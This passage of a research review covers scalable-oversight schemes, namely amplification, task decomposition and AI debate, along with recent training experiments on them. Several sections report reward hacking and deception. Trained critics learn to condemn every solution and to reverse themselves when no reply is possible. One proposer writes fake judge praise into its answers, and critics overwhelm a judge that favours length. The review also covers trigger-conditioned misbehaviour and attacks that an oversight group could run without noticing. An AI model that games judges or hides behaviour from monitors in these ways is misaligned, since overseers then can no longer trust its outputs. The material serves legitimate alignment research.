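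Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. His plan was to detect actions that serve a harmful purpose (informed oversight) and to find the situations in which a model would behave badly (worst-case training). He wrote that showing either task to be impossible would largely settle the matter against the whole approach.

### Knowing what the model knows

Informed oversight requires the overseer to know everything the model knows about whether a proposed action is good. Suppose a developer trains a model to write original fiction, and the model copies a passage from an obscure book. An overseer cleverer than the model could still miss the copying, and so reward plagiarism, because checking would mean searching every book.

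It helps if the overseer has the model's knowledge. Suppose the overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of the action's value, and the model chooses whichever action earns more. The model then picks action A over action B only when the overseer thinks A is better. If the designers trust the overseer's judgement over the model's and their own, they have reason to accept the choice. This argument fails wherever the model knows something relevant that the overseer does not. Such gaps matter more in training than elsewhere because, as *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out, when an overseer provides the feedback, the training objective itself rewards exploiting the overseer. The training algorithm alone may be enough to exploit these gaps, without a more sophisticated attacker.

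Christiano tried to state the requirement precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*. Let *C* be a computation, such as training a network and running it on a new image, and let A[*C*] be the question-answering system that oversees it. Consider every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to *C*. The overseer dominates *C* if an evaluator who learns facts about both sets of beliefs always expects the truth to match the overseer's. For any quantity *X*,

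E[*X* | facts about both] = E[the overseer's estimate of *X* | facts about both]

where E is the evaluator's expectation. A family of overseers is ascription universal if A[*C*] dominates *C* for every *C*. Christiano believed that the alignment of amplification depends largely on whether HCH has this property, and didn't expect it to if its members could receive inputs of any complexity, because some inputs would make people behave badly. Restricting the inputs causes a different difficulty. People have know-how that they can use only on large inputs, so an evaluator with that know-how would no longer defer to the restricted tree. The definition also depends on the evaluator. A tree that satisfies its builders may not satisfy a user who knows things they don't.

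### Preparing for the worst case

Even a fully informed overseer rewards only behaviour that occurs in training. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers can't show the model those factors, so no ordinary test would reveal the problem.

Worst-case training aims to produce a model that never fails unacceptably on any input. Christiano limited the goal to malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing harm, and set aside benign ones, in which it is merely incompetent. The main method is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause a failure and the developer trains the model on them. But if finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the fortieth takes about 35,000 years. Letting the adversary describe a situation instead of constructing it can help,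 for example "the model has just seen the factors of RSA-2048". The adversary then needs tools for examining the model's internal workings, because it has no actual input to run the model on.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports an early trial from 2022. A model proposed continuations of a text, and a classifier had to block any in which someone was injured. Human adversaries used a software tool to help them find injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples. People can recognise an injury when they read about one, but amplification is meant for tasks in which they might not recognise a failure. The adversary there would need an amplified overseer to judge what counts as a failure.

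### Security amplification

A trustworthy agent may still make an occasional random mistake. If each copy of the agent misbehaves on one day in a million, and the copies fail independently, a majority vote among three of them goes wrong on about three days in a trillion. Christiano called this reliability amplification. It doesn't help against a clever argument that persuades every copy to sabotage the work, because the copies then fail together.

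Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification means combining many agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The group would split every complex question into simpler ones, so that no member sees anything complex enough to contain an attack.

To measure complexity, imagine a person who generates questions at random, using any method that isn't deliberately harmful. If μ(*Q*) is the probability that this produces the question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

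k(*Q*) = −log₂ μ(*Q*)

A question that turns up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits. Two thresholds then matter:

- k₀ is the complexity at which splitting stops. Questions up to this level are foundational, meaning that they are too simple to divide further.
- k_A is the complexity of the simplest successful attack on one overseer.

The scheme needs k₀ < k_A. Otherwise, some indivisible questions might be attacks, and an overseer would have to read them whole. The scheme also needs every question above k₀ to split into strictly simpler pieces. Under both conditions, the group can reduce any dangerous question to pieces below k_A, so an attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on a person. Christiano hoped to repeat the step with groups made of groups.

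A subquestion is simpler than its parent question when many different questions could have led to it. For example, someone might ask "When did this event happen?" to work out whether the event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose each question leads to 16 subquestions, and the random process spends half its time generating a question and then picking one of its subquestions. A subquestion is then simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that could lead to it. This means the split has to discard about 5 bits of information, and a subquestion that repeats a manipulative text in full discards almost none.

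Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a well-briefed overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly ten and thirty-eight words of English. The assumption is testable for 10⁸ questions. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and a program could generate the rest for people to check. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity would need replacing, so the numbers are a rough guide to scale, not a safety margin.

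### The cost of small inputs

Low-bandwidth oversight limits what each overseer may see. An overseer receives a short message in which labels stand for longer material, and can pass a label on without opening it. Other overseers examine fragments and report back. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person reads as much as they can in between fifteen minutes and a day, and a single harmful text can corrupt that person.

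The first problem is lost competence. Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, pointed out that a translator's skill is a habit of reading whole sentences that the translator can't break down into explicit steps. Christiano accepted this loss. If tasks were split finely enough, the system might lose its knowledge of French altogether and have to look up each word in a dictionary, but he hoped it could still learn good ways to use outside information, including human translators.

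Some skills that seem indivisible may be divisible. Christiano tried a game in which two people argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, supports that by saying two lines meet at a 60-degree angle, and so on until the judge checks one pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily.

Low-bandwidth overseers see inputs too small to leave much room for common sense, so they follow explicit methods that people would have to work out beforehand. Because there are only finitely many possible inputs, a table of prepared answers could replace each human, which removes much of the appeal of learning from human reasoning. A critic concluded that amplification could be aligned if it used small pieces, or competitive if it used large ones, but not both. Christiano answered that the aim was to match particular training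 methods, such as reinforcement learning, and not every skill that people have acquired. The need for speed also limits the constraints a designer can impose. Christiano thought a safe system ten times slower than its rivals would have almost no chance against them.

The second drawback is that some attacks are invisible to every individual overseer. Many simple overseers passing messages can in principle carry out any computation, as a computer can with simple circuits. An attacker could therefore encode a program in an input, and the group would execute it while each overseer did only harmless work, such as copying a symbol or comparing two. The group would then resemble Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, except that an outsider would have written the rules. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software by chaining together fragments of its own legitimate code. Small inputs protect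 the individual overseer from manipulation, but they also make it harder for anyone to notice this kind of attack.

### Search inside the tree

The hardest case for amplification is a problem that people solve by a flash of insight. They can't say where the idea came from, so the overseer can't divide the work into questions. The tree could instead generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and keep the best, but this brute-force search is a powerful form of optimisation.

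Suppose the tree's method of evaluating candidates gives a top score to one disastrous candidate in a trillion. A person who considers 100 million candidates has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering one. A search through all strings of 50 bits covers about 10¹⁵ candidates, more than a thousand of them disastrous. The search is likely to return one of these if few sound candidates score as high. Dividing the work among a million honest overseers doesn't reduce this risk, because each of them applies the same evaluation. Limits on the search, such as quantilisers, reduce the danger but make the system somewhat less capable.

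Christiano answered that the tree doesn't need to find solutions safely if it can evaluate them securely. The important question is then whether evaluation can be split into small pieces. Christiano thought it might be, because checking whether a candidate is dangerous may require only searches easier than the one that produced it, so each check could rest on simpler checks. Another participant replied that this merely moves the alignment problem, because if the overseers faithfully carry out their steps, their values no longer matter, and alignment depends entirely on the search method and how the tree scores the results.

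Brute force is also far too slow for large problems. One proposed remedy is to search short strings first, train the model to predict which branches look promising, and use its predictions to guide longer searches. This makes the search practical, but distillation stores what the model learns in its weights, where the overseer cannot read it. The overseer may therefore not know why the search favours some candidates.

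Selection can also arise without anyone planning it. A tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people would pass around an immense number of ideas, and those best at spreading would spread whether or not they were good. Christiano proposed that the tree check transcripts of its own work and discard the suspicious ones. Suppose one computation in a million goes wrong at random, and a check is ten times as likely to go wrong because it takes more work. A majority of three checks would then fail about three times in ten billion. This gain depends on the checks failing independently. An input that reliably corrupts the work might corrupt all the checks too, unless the tree as a whole can recognise everything its parts are doing, which is the universality condition.

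### The 2018 experiments

The experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018 tested a narrower question, whether a model could learn from a moving target without an outside reward. The five tasks were applying a rule many times, finding a variable's value from a chain of 64 definitions, summing a function over every input that fits a pattern, finding the length of the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and finding the label attached to a connected group of points.

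The system automatically received correct answers to some simple questions, such as whether two points are connected, and these were its source of ground truth. The program that stood in for the human split the other questions into smaller ones. The researchers started with small problems and made them larger whenever the model could predict at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. For comparison, they trained a similar model directly on correct answers.

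Amplification solved all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown in training and about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 questions to the program that split up the problems, depending on the task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This supports the economic case for the method, since an expert may be able to show how to split thousands of problems but could not solve millions of them.

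The experiments could not test the dispute about alignment. A program supplied correct ways to split every question, so the results do not show whether people can divide real problems. The tasks had exact answers, nobody was trying to attack the system, and the model learned by imitation instead of maximising anyone's approval. The researchers also chose training questions that covered all the necessary subquestions, which the designer of a realistic system would have to do.

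Yudkowsky's objection about imitation is affected by the fact that the tree exists only to produce training examples, and the finished model may solve the task by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues valued this freedom because treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient. It also means that inspecting every step in the tree wouldn't show how the model reaches its answers, so informed oversight and worst-case training have to examine the trained model too.

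### Tests of decomposition since 2024

Newer experiments use language models and realistic tasks. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had an agent organise its software tools by function and split each task to match what those tools could do. The agent's success rate on complete tasks was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of the comparison methods. This supports Christiano's assumption that dividing tasks adds ability, but success rates don't show whether the agent pursued the right aim.

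Dividing a task can also help people check a model's work. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) trained a model to split programs into pieces that people could easily understand and repair. The researchers trained it on measurements of how much each split helped and on annotators' criticisms. People solved 33.3% more problems with the model's help. Tests can show whether a repaired program works, so the researchers had the kind of outside score that amplification usually lacks.

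The most relevant test for oversight is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5-mini split a question into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence. A person answered any subtask where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined the answers. The paper tested this method on the questions where the model was least sure of its overall answer. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult academic questions) and by 10 on factual questions that require searching. The final test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so each figure comes from a small sample.

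The gain was zero on all three datasets about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but left out whether the AI was acting deceptively. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the general fault as losing the evaluation's objective when the model splits the task, and treats preventing this as an open problem.

If that explanation is right, the result supports the weaker part of Yudkowsky's first objection, that competent answers to the parts may leave the main question unanswered. The failure occurred without an attacker or a hostile model. A designer could require each split to include the original question about safety, and could give at least one overseer enough of the case to answer it. The second measure conflicts with low-bandwidth oversight, which is designed so that no one sees the whole case.

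A subtask can be done well and still harm the overall task. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes an agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes comparison easier but hides that one annual contract renews next week. Cancelling a cheap, little-used tool closes the budget gap but breaks a connection that another tool needs. Scoring each subtask separately would reward these mistakes, because each subtask succeeds by its own standard.

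*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, likewise finds that agents often complete most steps correctly and still fail the task. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. The review suggests that real agents do worse on long tasks than such calculations imply, because they rarely notice and undo early errors.

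*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that it is hard to extend human decomposition to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI to divide them into parts that a human-level AI can judge. Gandhi and colleagues have already trained agents that choose the number and content of their subtasks. But in the original scheme, the goal was implicit in how a human split questions and combined the answers. Once a model is rewarded for how it splits a task, it could learn to divide the task so that no part contains the damaging fact, so the split itself needs oversight.

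### Where experiments could settle the dispute

Christiano thought the disagreement was almost entirely technical and wanted to find simple tasks on which the two sides would predict different results. Researchers can test several of their differences this way by measuring whether short inputs to a careful overseer contain attacks, whether a divided evaluation catches bad solutions as the search gets larger, and how quickly good behaviour declines over repeated rounds of imperfect imitation. The results on deception suggest that a model's default way of splitting a task is unsafe for oversight, but they don't show that a well-designed split would fail, since Xu and colleagues did not train the model to preserve the question.

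A participant in the original discussions suggested a way to test whether the missing outside score matters. In AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, a fixed calculation decides who has won, and the player can't influence it. An experimenter could replace this calculation with an evaluator that still tries to identify the winner but sees only part of the board and relies on the player for information about the rest. If play remained sound over many rounds, that would count against Yudkowsky's second objection.

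Behaviour in extreme situations is harder to test. Another participant argued that alignment matters most when a system is very capable and in very strange circumstances, and that even the first round of amplification might fail to preserve alignment in those conditions. Christiano's main concern was also whether a model would remain cooperative in such cases. Experiments on today's models can show that a scheme fails under mild conditions, but success under those conditions doesn't settle whether alignment would survive extreme ones.

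## What debaters learn when only winning is rewarded

Debate rewards its players for winning, and its designers hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. Tyre (2022), in *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, states the assumption that, with enough skill, "the optimal debate strategy converges to making valid arguments for true conclusions". If this assumption holds, more training makes debate safer, but otherwise it makes the players better at whatever else persuades the judge.

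Tyre doubts the assumption because of how public argument tends to go. A simple, attractive idea can be false for reasons that take a short textbook to explain, and every extra step gives an opponent something to attack. One reader replied that debate ought to favour short arguments, since each uncertain step makes a conclusion less likely. But a long argument whose steps are all sound can still lose if the judge loses patience or trust along the way.

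Competition between the debaters doesn't correct the judge's bias either. Tyre compares this to a market where buyers expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Competition still pushes the price down to the cost of production, but producers make too many lollipops. Similarly, competition pushes each debater towards the most persuasive argument available, which depends on the judge's biases.

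Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation can sway human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate between two models about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's later turns in a manipulative style, for example by padding the argument or filling it with jargon, and they did this equally often to the right and the wrong side. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers told the models to argue this way and kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The result therefore shows a weakness that training could exploit, but it doesn't measure how often training would lead models to exploit it.

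### Why the payoffs must be opposed

A critic has a reason to expose flaws only if it gains when the proposer loses. Suppose a win earns 1 and a critic has found a real flaw that is hard to explain. If it says nothing, it wins half the time. If it raises the flaw, it wins 48% of the time, the proposer wins 42%, and in the other 10% the judge is too confused to decide. If the players split the reward when the judge can't decide, raising the flaw earns the critic 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.53 on average, which beats the 0.50 it gets for silence. If both get nothing in those cases, raising the flaw earns only 0.48, so the critic does better by staying silent.

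In AI debate, penalising both debaters for an inconclusive result would hide a real flaw from the judge, although it might improve an ordinary discussion between people. The same danger arises whenever the debaters' combined reward can vary, because both then benefit from keeping it high.

Debaters also need a reason to address each other's claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an abandoned format in which two models each proposed a solution. The judge scored each model only on the quality of its final answer, so neither had a reason to engage with the other.

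Players with exactly opposed payoffs can still sometimes cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Two players who have bet on different outcomes of a dangerous experiment may both want the judge to run it, because each expects to win. Using copies of one model as the debaters removes most such cases, because the copies start with the same beliefs.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

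A 2026 training experiment showed that opposed rewards do not make the critic honest. Earlier training experiments assigned the debaters their sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one model defended the correct answer to a question about a short story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. Training improved the judge's accuracy, but because the sides were assigned, the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

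Wells and colleagues let the model choose in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The main judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second set of runs used Qwen3-30B as a stronger judge. The researchers compared four kinds of training.

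| Training | What the model writes before the verdict | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Solution | Judge |
| Two-turn debate | Solution, critique | Judge |
| Four-turn debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal, final critique | Judge |
| Ground truth | Solution | Answer key |

Accuracy on new problems rose under all four methods. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate did better than consultancy and worse than the answer key, as predicted. With the stronger judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already separate correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly.

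Meanwhile, in the four-turn debate, the weak judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but the decline was slower and less severe.

The transcripts show why the decline occurred. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate, repeatedly and in harsh, emotional language, whether or not the solution contained an error. In the four-turn debate, it also learned to approve of the solution in its first critique and then reverse itself in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The weak judge rarely resisted either tactic.

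These results come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They also did not test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer learns. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. The experiment is stronger evidence that empty criticism can win than that debate works better than consultancy.

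### Two causes in the rules

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game, one of which is the critic's reward. The critic earns it by getting the solution rejected and has no separate incentive to be honest, so it gains nothing by admitting that a correct solution is correct.

This problem grows as the proposer improves. If the proposer is right half the time and the judge is accurate, an honest critic wins half its debates. Once the proposer is right 90% of the time, the honest critic wins 10% and can win more only by misleading the judge. Instructions don't remove the incentive. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but after training it attacked and nitpicked just as a critic with an adversarial prompt did.

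The other feature is that the critic always speaks last. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified debate in which players can reveal only true facts and the judge updates correctly on each one. Suppose the judge has time for two facts out of four, one from each player. Facts A and B together suggest yes, and so do C and D, but B and C together suggest no, and so do A and D. Whichever fact the first player reveals, the second can add one that makes the pair support its own side.

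Kovařík and Carey proved that, in this model, going second is never worse than going first and is often better. The advantage disappears if each player has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact without the other's help. Otherwise, choosing the order at random makes the game fair to both players, but the judge can still reach the wrong conclusion in a particular debate.

People do not always favour the last speaker. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues' judges chose the right suspect 63% of the time when the side arguing for the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second and had the last word. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. But the earlier physics debates between people showed a similar effect. A dishonest player who went first could break the problem down in a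 misleading way and then fill in the parts with individually true claims, which the honest player found hard to rebut. A designer would therefore need to measure how speaking order affects the particular judge being used.

### Replacing the critic with an estimator

Prover-estimator debate prevents emotional critiques by replacing the critic with an estimator that only assigns probabilities to the prover's claims. Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game and reported in *When Debate Fails* that it did not produce truthful or robust reasoning.

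The researchers used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that one answer was correct. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human who settles the last claim. It judged the claim several times, and the majority verdict was used. Most runs used separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, and the researchers also tried models with three and eight billion parameters.

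After every round of training, the estimator adjusted its probabilities to match the stronger model's verdicts. Its measure of error was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. The prover trained with reinforcement learning once every five rounds, and its reward favoured finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

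Neither player made clear progress. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely differed from those of the untrained model. The larger models showed no steady improvement either. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

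Guan and Hou's abstract describes players that converge on degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the players hardly learned. The prover still behaved much like the untrained model, so it had not discovered a winning trick. It also had few chances to discover one, since a run of 100 rounds updated it only about 20 times.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they had no direct measure of obfuscated arguments. They also changed the incentives by training the estimator to match verdicts supplied from outside, whereas in the original game its payoff is the negative of the prover's. The study shows that a small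 model cannot easily play this game, but it did not test what a capable one would learn from it.

It advises introducing the parts of the game one at a time. A designer would first check that the verdicts on the simplest claims are reliable, then train the estimator on a fixed set of claims until its probabilities are accurate. The two players would train together only after that, so the designer can test both conditions before adding the pressure to win.

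### Penalties and closing statements

Wells and colleagues suggest two changes that keep the critic. The game could impose a large penalty on the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and both players could write their closing statements at the same time.

Penalizing invented flaws works only if something can tell them from real ones. The closest test of this idea is in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to verify mathematical proofs. The verifier listed the flaws in a proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close that score was to a human expert's. It could therefore earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

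To stop this, the researchers trained a second checker on experts' assessments of such reports. It judged whether the flaws existed and whether they justified the score. The verifier's reward then became

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the report

where format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A report with the right score but worthless reasons now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality figures come from the second checker, whose approval the training rewarded, so they may overstate the improvement.

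This success depended on conditions that debate usually lacks. Experts originally labelled both the proofs and the reports, although the last two rounds of training used automatic labels instead. The verifier was also rewarded for agreeing with the experts, whereas a critic in a debate is rewarded for getting the solution rejected.

In an ordinary debate, the judge that believed an invented flaw might also be the one responsible for detecting it. Mistaken penalties could then discourage honest critics from raising real flaws. Suppose raising a real flaw increases the critic's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and winning is worth 1. If the judge wrongly calls such critiques spurious 20% of the time and the penalty is 2, the expected penalty is 0.4, which exceeds the expected gain of 0.3. Giving the proposer the points the critic loses would keep the game zero-sum, but it would also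 reward the proposer for calling every critique spurious.

Simultaneous closing statements would stop the critic from tailoring its statement to the proposer's, but the critic could still reverse its position because the proposer could not reply. A rule against new claims in the closing statement would help, but the judge would have to recognise when a claim is new.

Wells and colleagues do not know whether such changes would make debate robust or merely lead to subtler failures. One result from Google DeepMind suggests both can happen. When the proposer spoke last in debates before a deliberately weakened judge, verdicts became more reliable, but the proposer learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic of misconduct.

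### Whether a dishonest critic does any harm

If developers will use only the proposer after training, they may not need an honest critic. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, proposals became more accurate even as the judge rejected more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge believed them, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

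This is possible because training compares solutions with one another. Wells and colleagues had the model attempt each problem eight times and rewarded each attempt relative to the average of the eight. Suppose four attempts are correct, and a good judge accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The average reward is then 0.55, and correct solutions score 0.35 above it on average. If a harsh critic reduces the acceptance rates to 20% and 5%, the average reward falls to 0.125, but correct solutions still score 0.075 above it, so training continues to favour them even though the proposer loses most of its debates.

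The second pair of acceptance rates gives a weaker signal, so it takes about 18 times as many debates to estimate the difference in acceptance between correct and incorrect solutions with the same relative precision. If the critic becomes equally persuasive against both, the difference disappears and the proposer learns nothing about correctness. Even if correct solutions are accepted more often on average, the proposer may not learn to produce them, because it may find one kind of false solution that survives criticism better than correct ones do.

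If the benefit comes mainly from having a critic at all, a developer could leave the critic fixed and avoid training it to be dishonest. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting stronger critiques barely improved the proposer's accuracy over using a prompted critic as it was. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. This may be because training, unlike best-of-n, can gradually teach a proposer to defeat a critic that never adapts.

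A dishonest critic matters more if developers also want to use debate to check answers after training, since they would then rely directly on the judge's verdicts. Using the same weights for proposer and critic may create another problem, because the model that writes the proposals has also practised deceiving the judge. Neither experiment tested whether this deception carries over to other tasks. On problems without an answer key, developers also could not tell whether proposals were still improving. They would need to mix in some questions with known answers and check that the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

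## Limiting how much the critic may say

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the judge became less reliable as debate training went on. In the Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge stayed reliable throughout, but this depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The Google DeepMind study, published in August 2026, is the most direct evidence that debate training needs a constraint beyond the reward for winning.

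### How the limit worked

Both players were the same model, one in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers trained on half of the problems and held out the other half for measurement. When the judge tried to solve the held-out problems itself, it got 67% right. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the run.

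The limit applied only to the text that the judge could see. A critic could reason in private for as long as it liked, but then had to fit its case into the allowance. The prompt stated the limit and the reward enforced it:

critic's reward = (1 − *r*) − *c* × (words over the limit)

Here *r* is the proposer's share of the judge's eight votes and *c* is a fixed rate. If *c* were 0.01, for example, the critic would lose 0.2 for a critique that ran 20 words over, so the extra words would benefit the critic only if they changed at least two of the eight votes.

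For each training example, a program picked one turn at random, kept everything before it fixed, sampled several versions of that turn and continued each version to a verdict. Only the chosen turn affected the weights, so about half of the training was on the proposer's turns. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable.

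The study compared debate with two kinds of single-player training. One, the baseline, trained a proposer against the same judge with no critic. The other rewarded the proposer according to the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge-based method could achieve.

### Measuring the judge's reliability

A judge can fail in two directions. A persuasive proposer gets it to accept wrong answers, and a persuasive critic gets it to reject right ones. Kenton and colleagues tracked both with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts:

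- TP, correct answers that the judge accepts
- TN, wrong answers that the judge rejects
- FP, wrong answers that the judge accepts
- FN, correct answers that the judge rejects

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020) explain in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that the coefficient is high only if the judge does well on all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), while plain accuracy can look good when most cases are of one kind. If the proposer is right three quarters of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

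The table shows three imaginary judges. Each marks 1,000 solutions, of which 750 are correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 675 of 750 | 50 of 250 | 87.5% | 0.68 |
| Misled by the proposer | 750 of 750 | 225 of 250 | 77.5% | 0.28 |
| Misled by the critic | 225 of 750 | 5 of 250 | 47% | 0.29 |

The study treats a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking, but MCC also depends somewhat on how often the proposer is right. If the proposer's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, the careful judge's MCC would drop from 0.70 to 0.68 with unchanged error rates. This effect is small over the range of accuracies in the study, but it would matter for a proposer that was nearly always right.

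### What adding a critic changed

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge's reward and the true one. The debate figure pools four runs, three with different word limits and one with a different prompt, and the baseline figure pools three. Kenton and colleagues calculated a probability of 99.9% that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because repeated attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together. The 45% is less certain still, since it relies on a single run with the answer key. A peak one point higher or lower in that run would have made it 37% or 57%.

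The results after the peak matter more. The baseline's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising, so a developer who saw only the reward would not know when to stop. Stopping at the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who had one would train on it directly. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed there, so stopping late did little harm. Comparing the two methods at their peaks favours the baseline, because the researchers needed the answers to find those peaks.

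The win rate can hold steady while both debaters improve at the same pace, so the researchers set each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither gained consistently on the other's past versions.

The transcripts show that the baseline learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch,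 which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 might already be finished, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, and the correct answer is 704. The proposer also included praise for its solution ("Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win."), and the judge accepted the solution. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic present, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop these habits. In one debate with a 100-word limit, it found a lower bound for a quantity and wrongly assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in about 70 words that an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution at this bound. The judge checked the point and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contained a contradiction, but the judge worked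 through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

Some of the difference may come from the lower learning rate. At any given step, the debating proposer had received fewer and smaller updates than the baseline, so it was under less optimisation pressure. A baseline trained at the same rate would show how much this matters. The learning rate is unlikely to explain everything, because debate also reached a higher peak, and unlimited critics made accuracy collapse instead of delaying its decline.

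Training on a judge's verdicts also carried over to new problems more easily than training on correct answers. The gap between reward on training problems and on held-out ones was much larger with correct answers than with the judge, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size increased this difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable training problems could teach a model a habit that it uses everywhere.

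### What happened without the limit

When critiques had no word limit, they grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour length, and the critic had learned to exploit this. If the critic wins no matter what the proposer writes, the proposer can't learn from the outcome.

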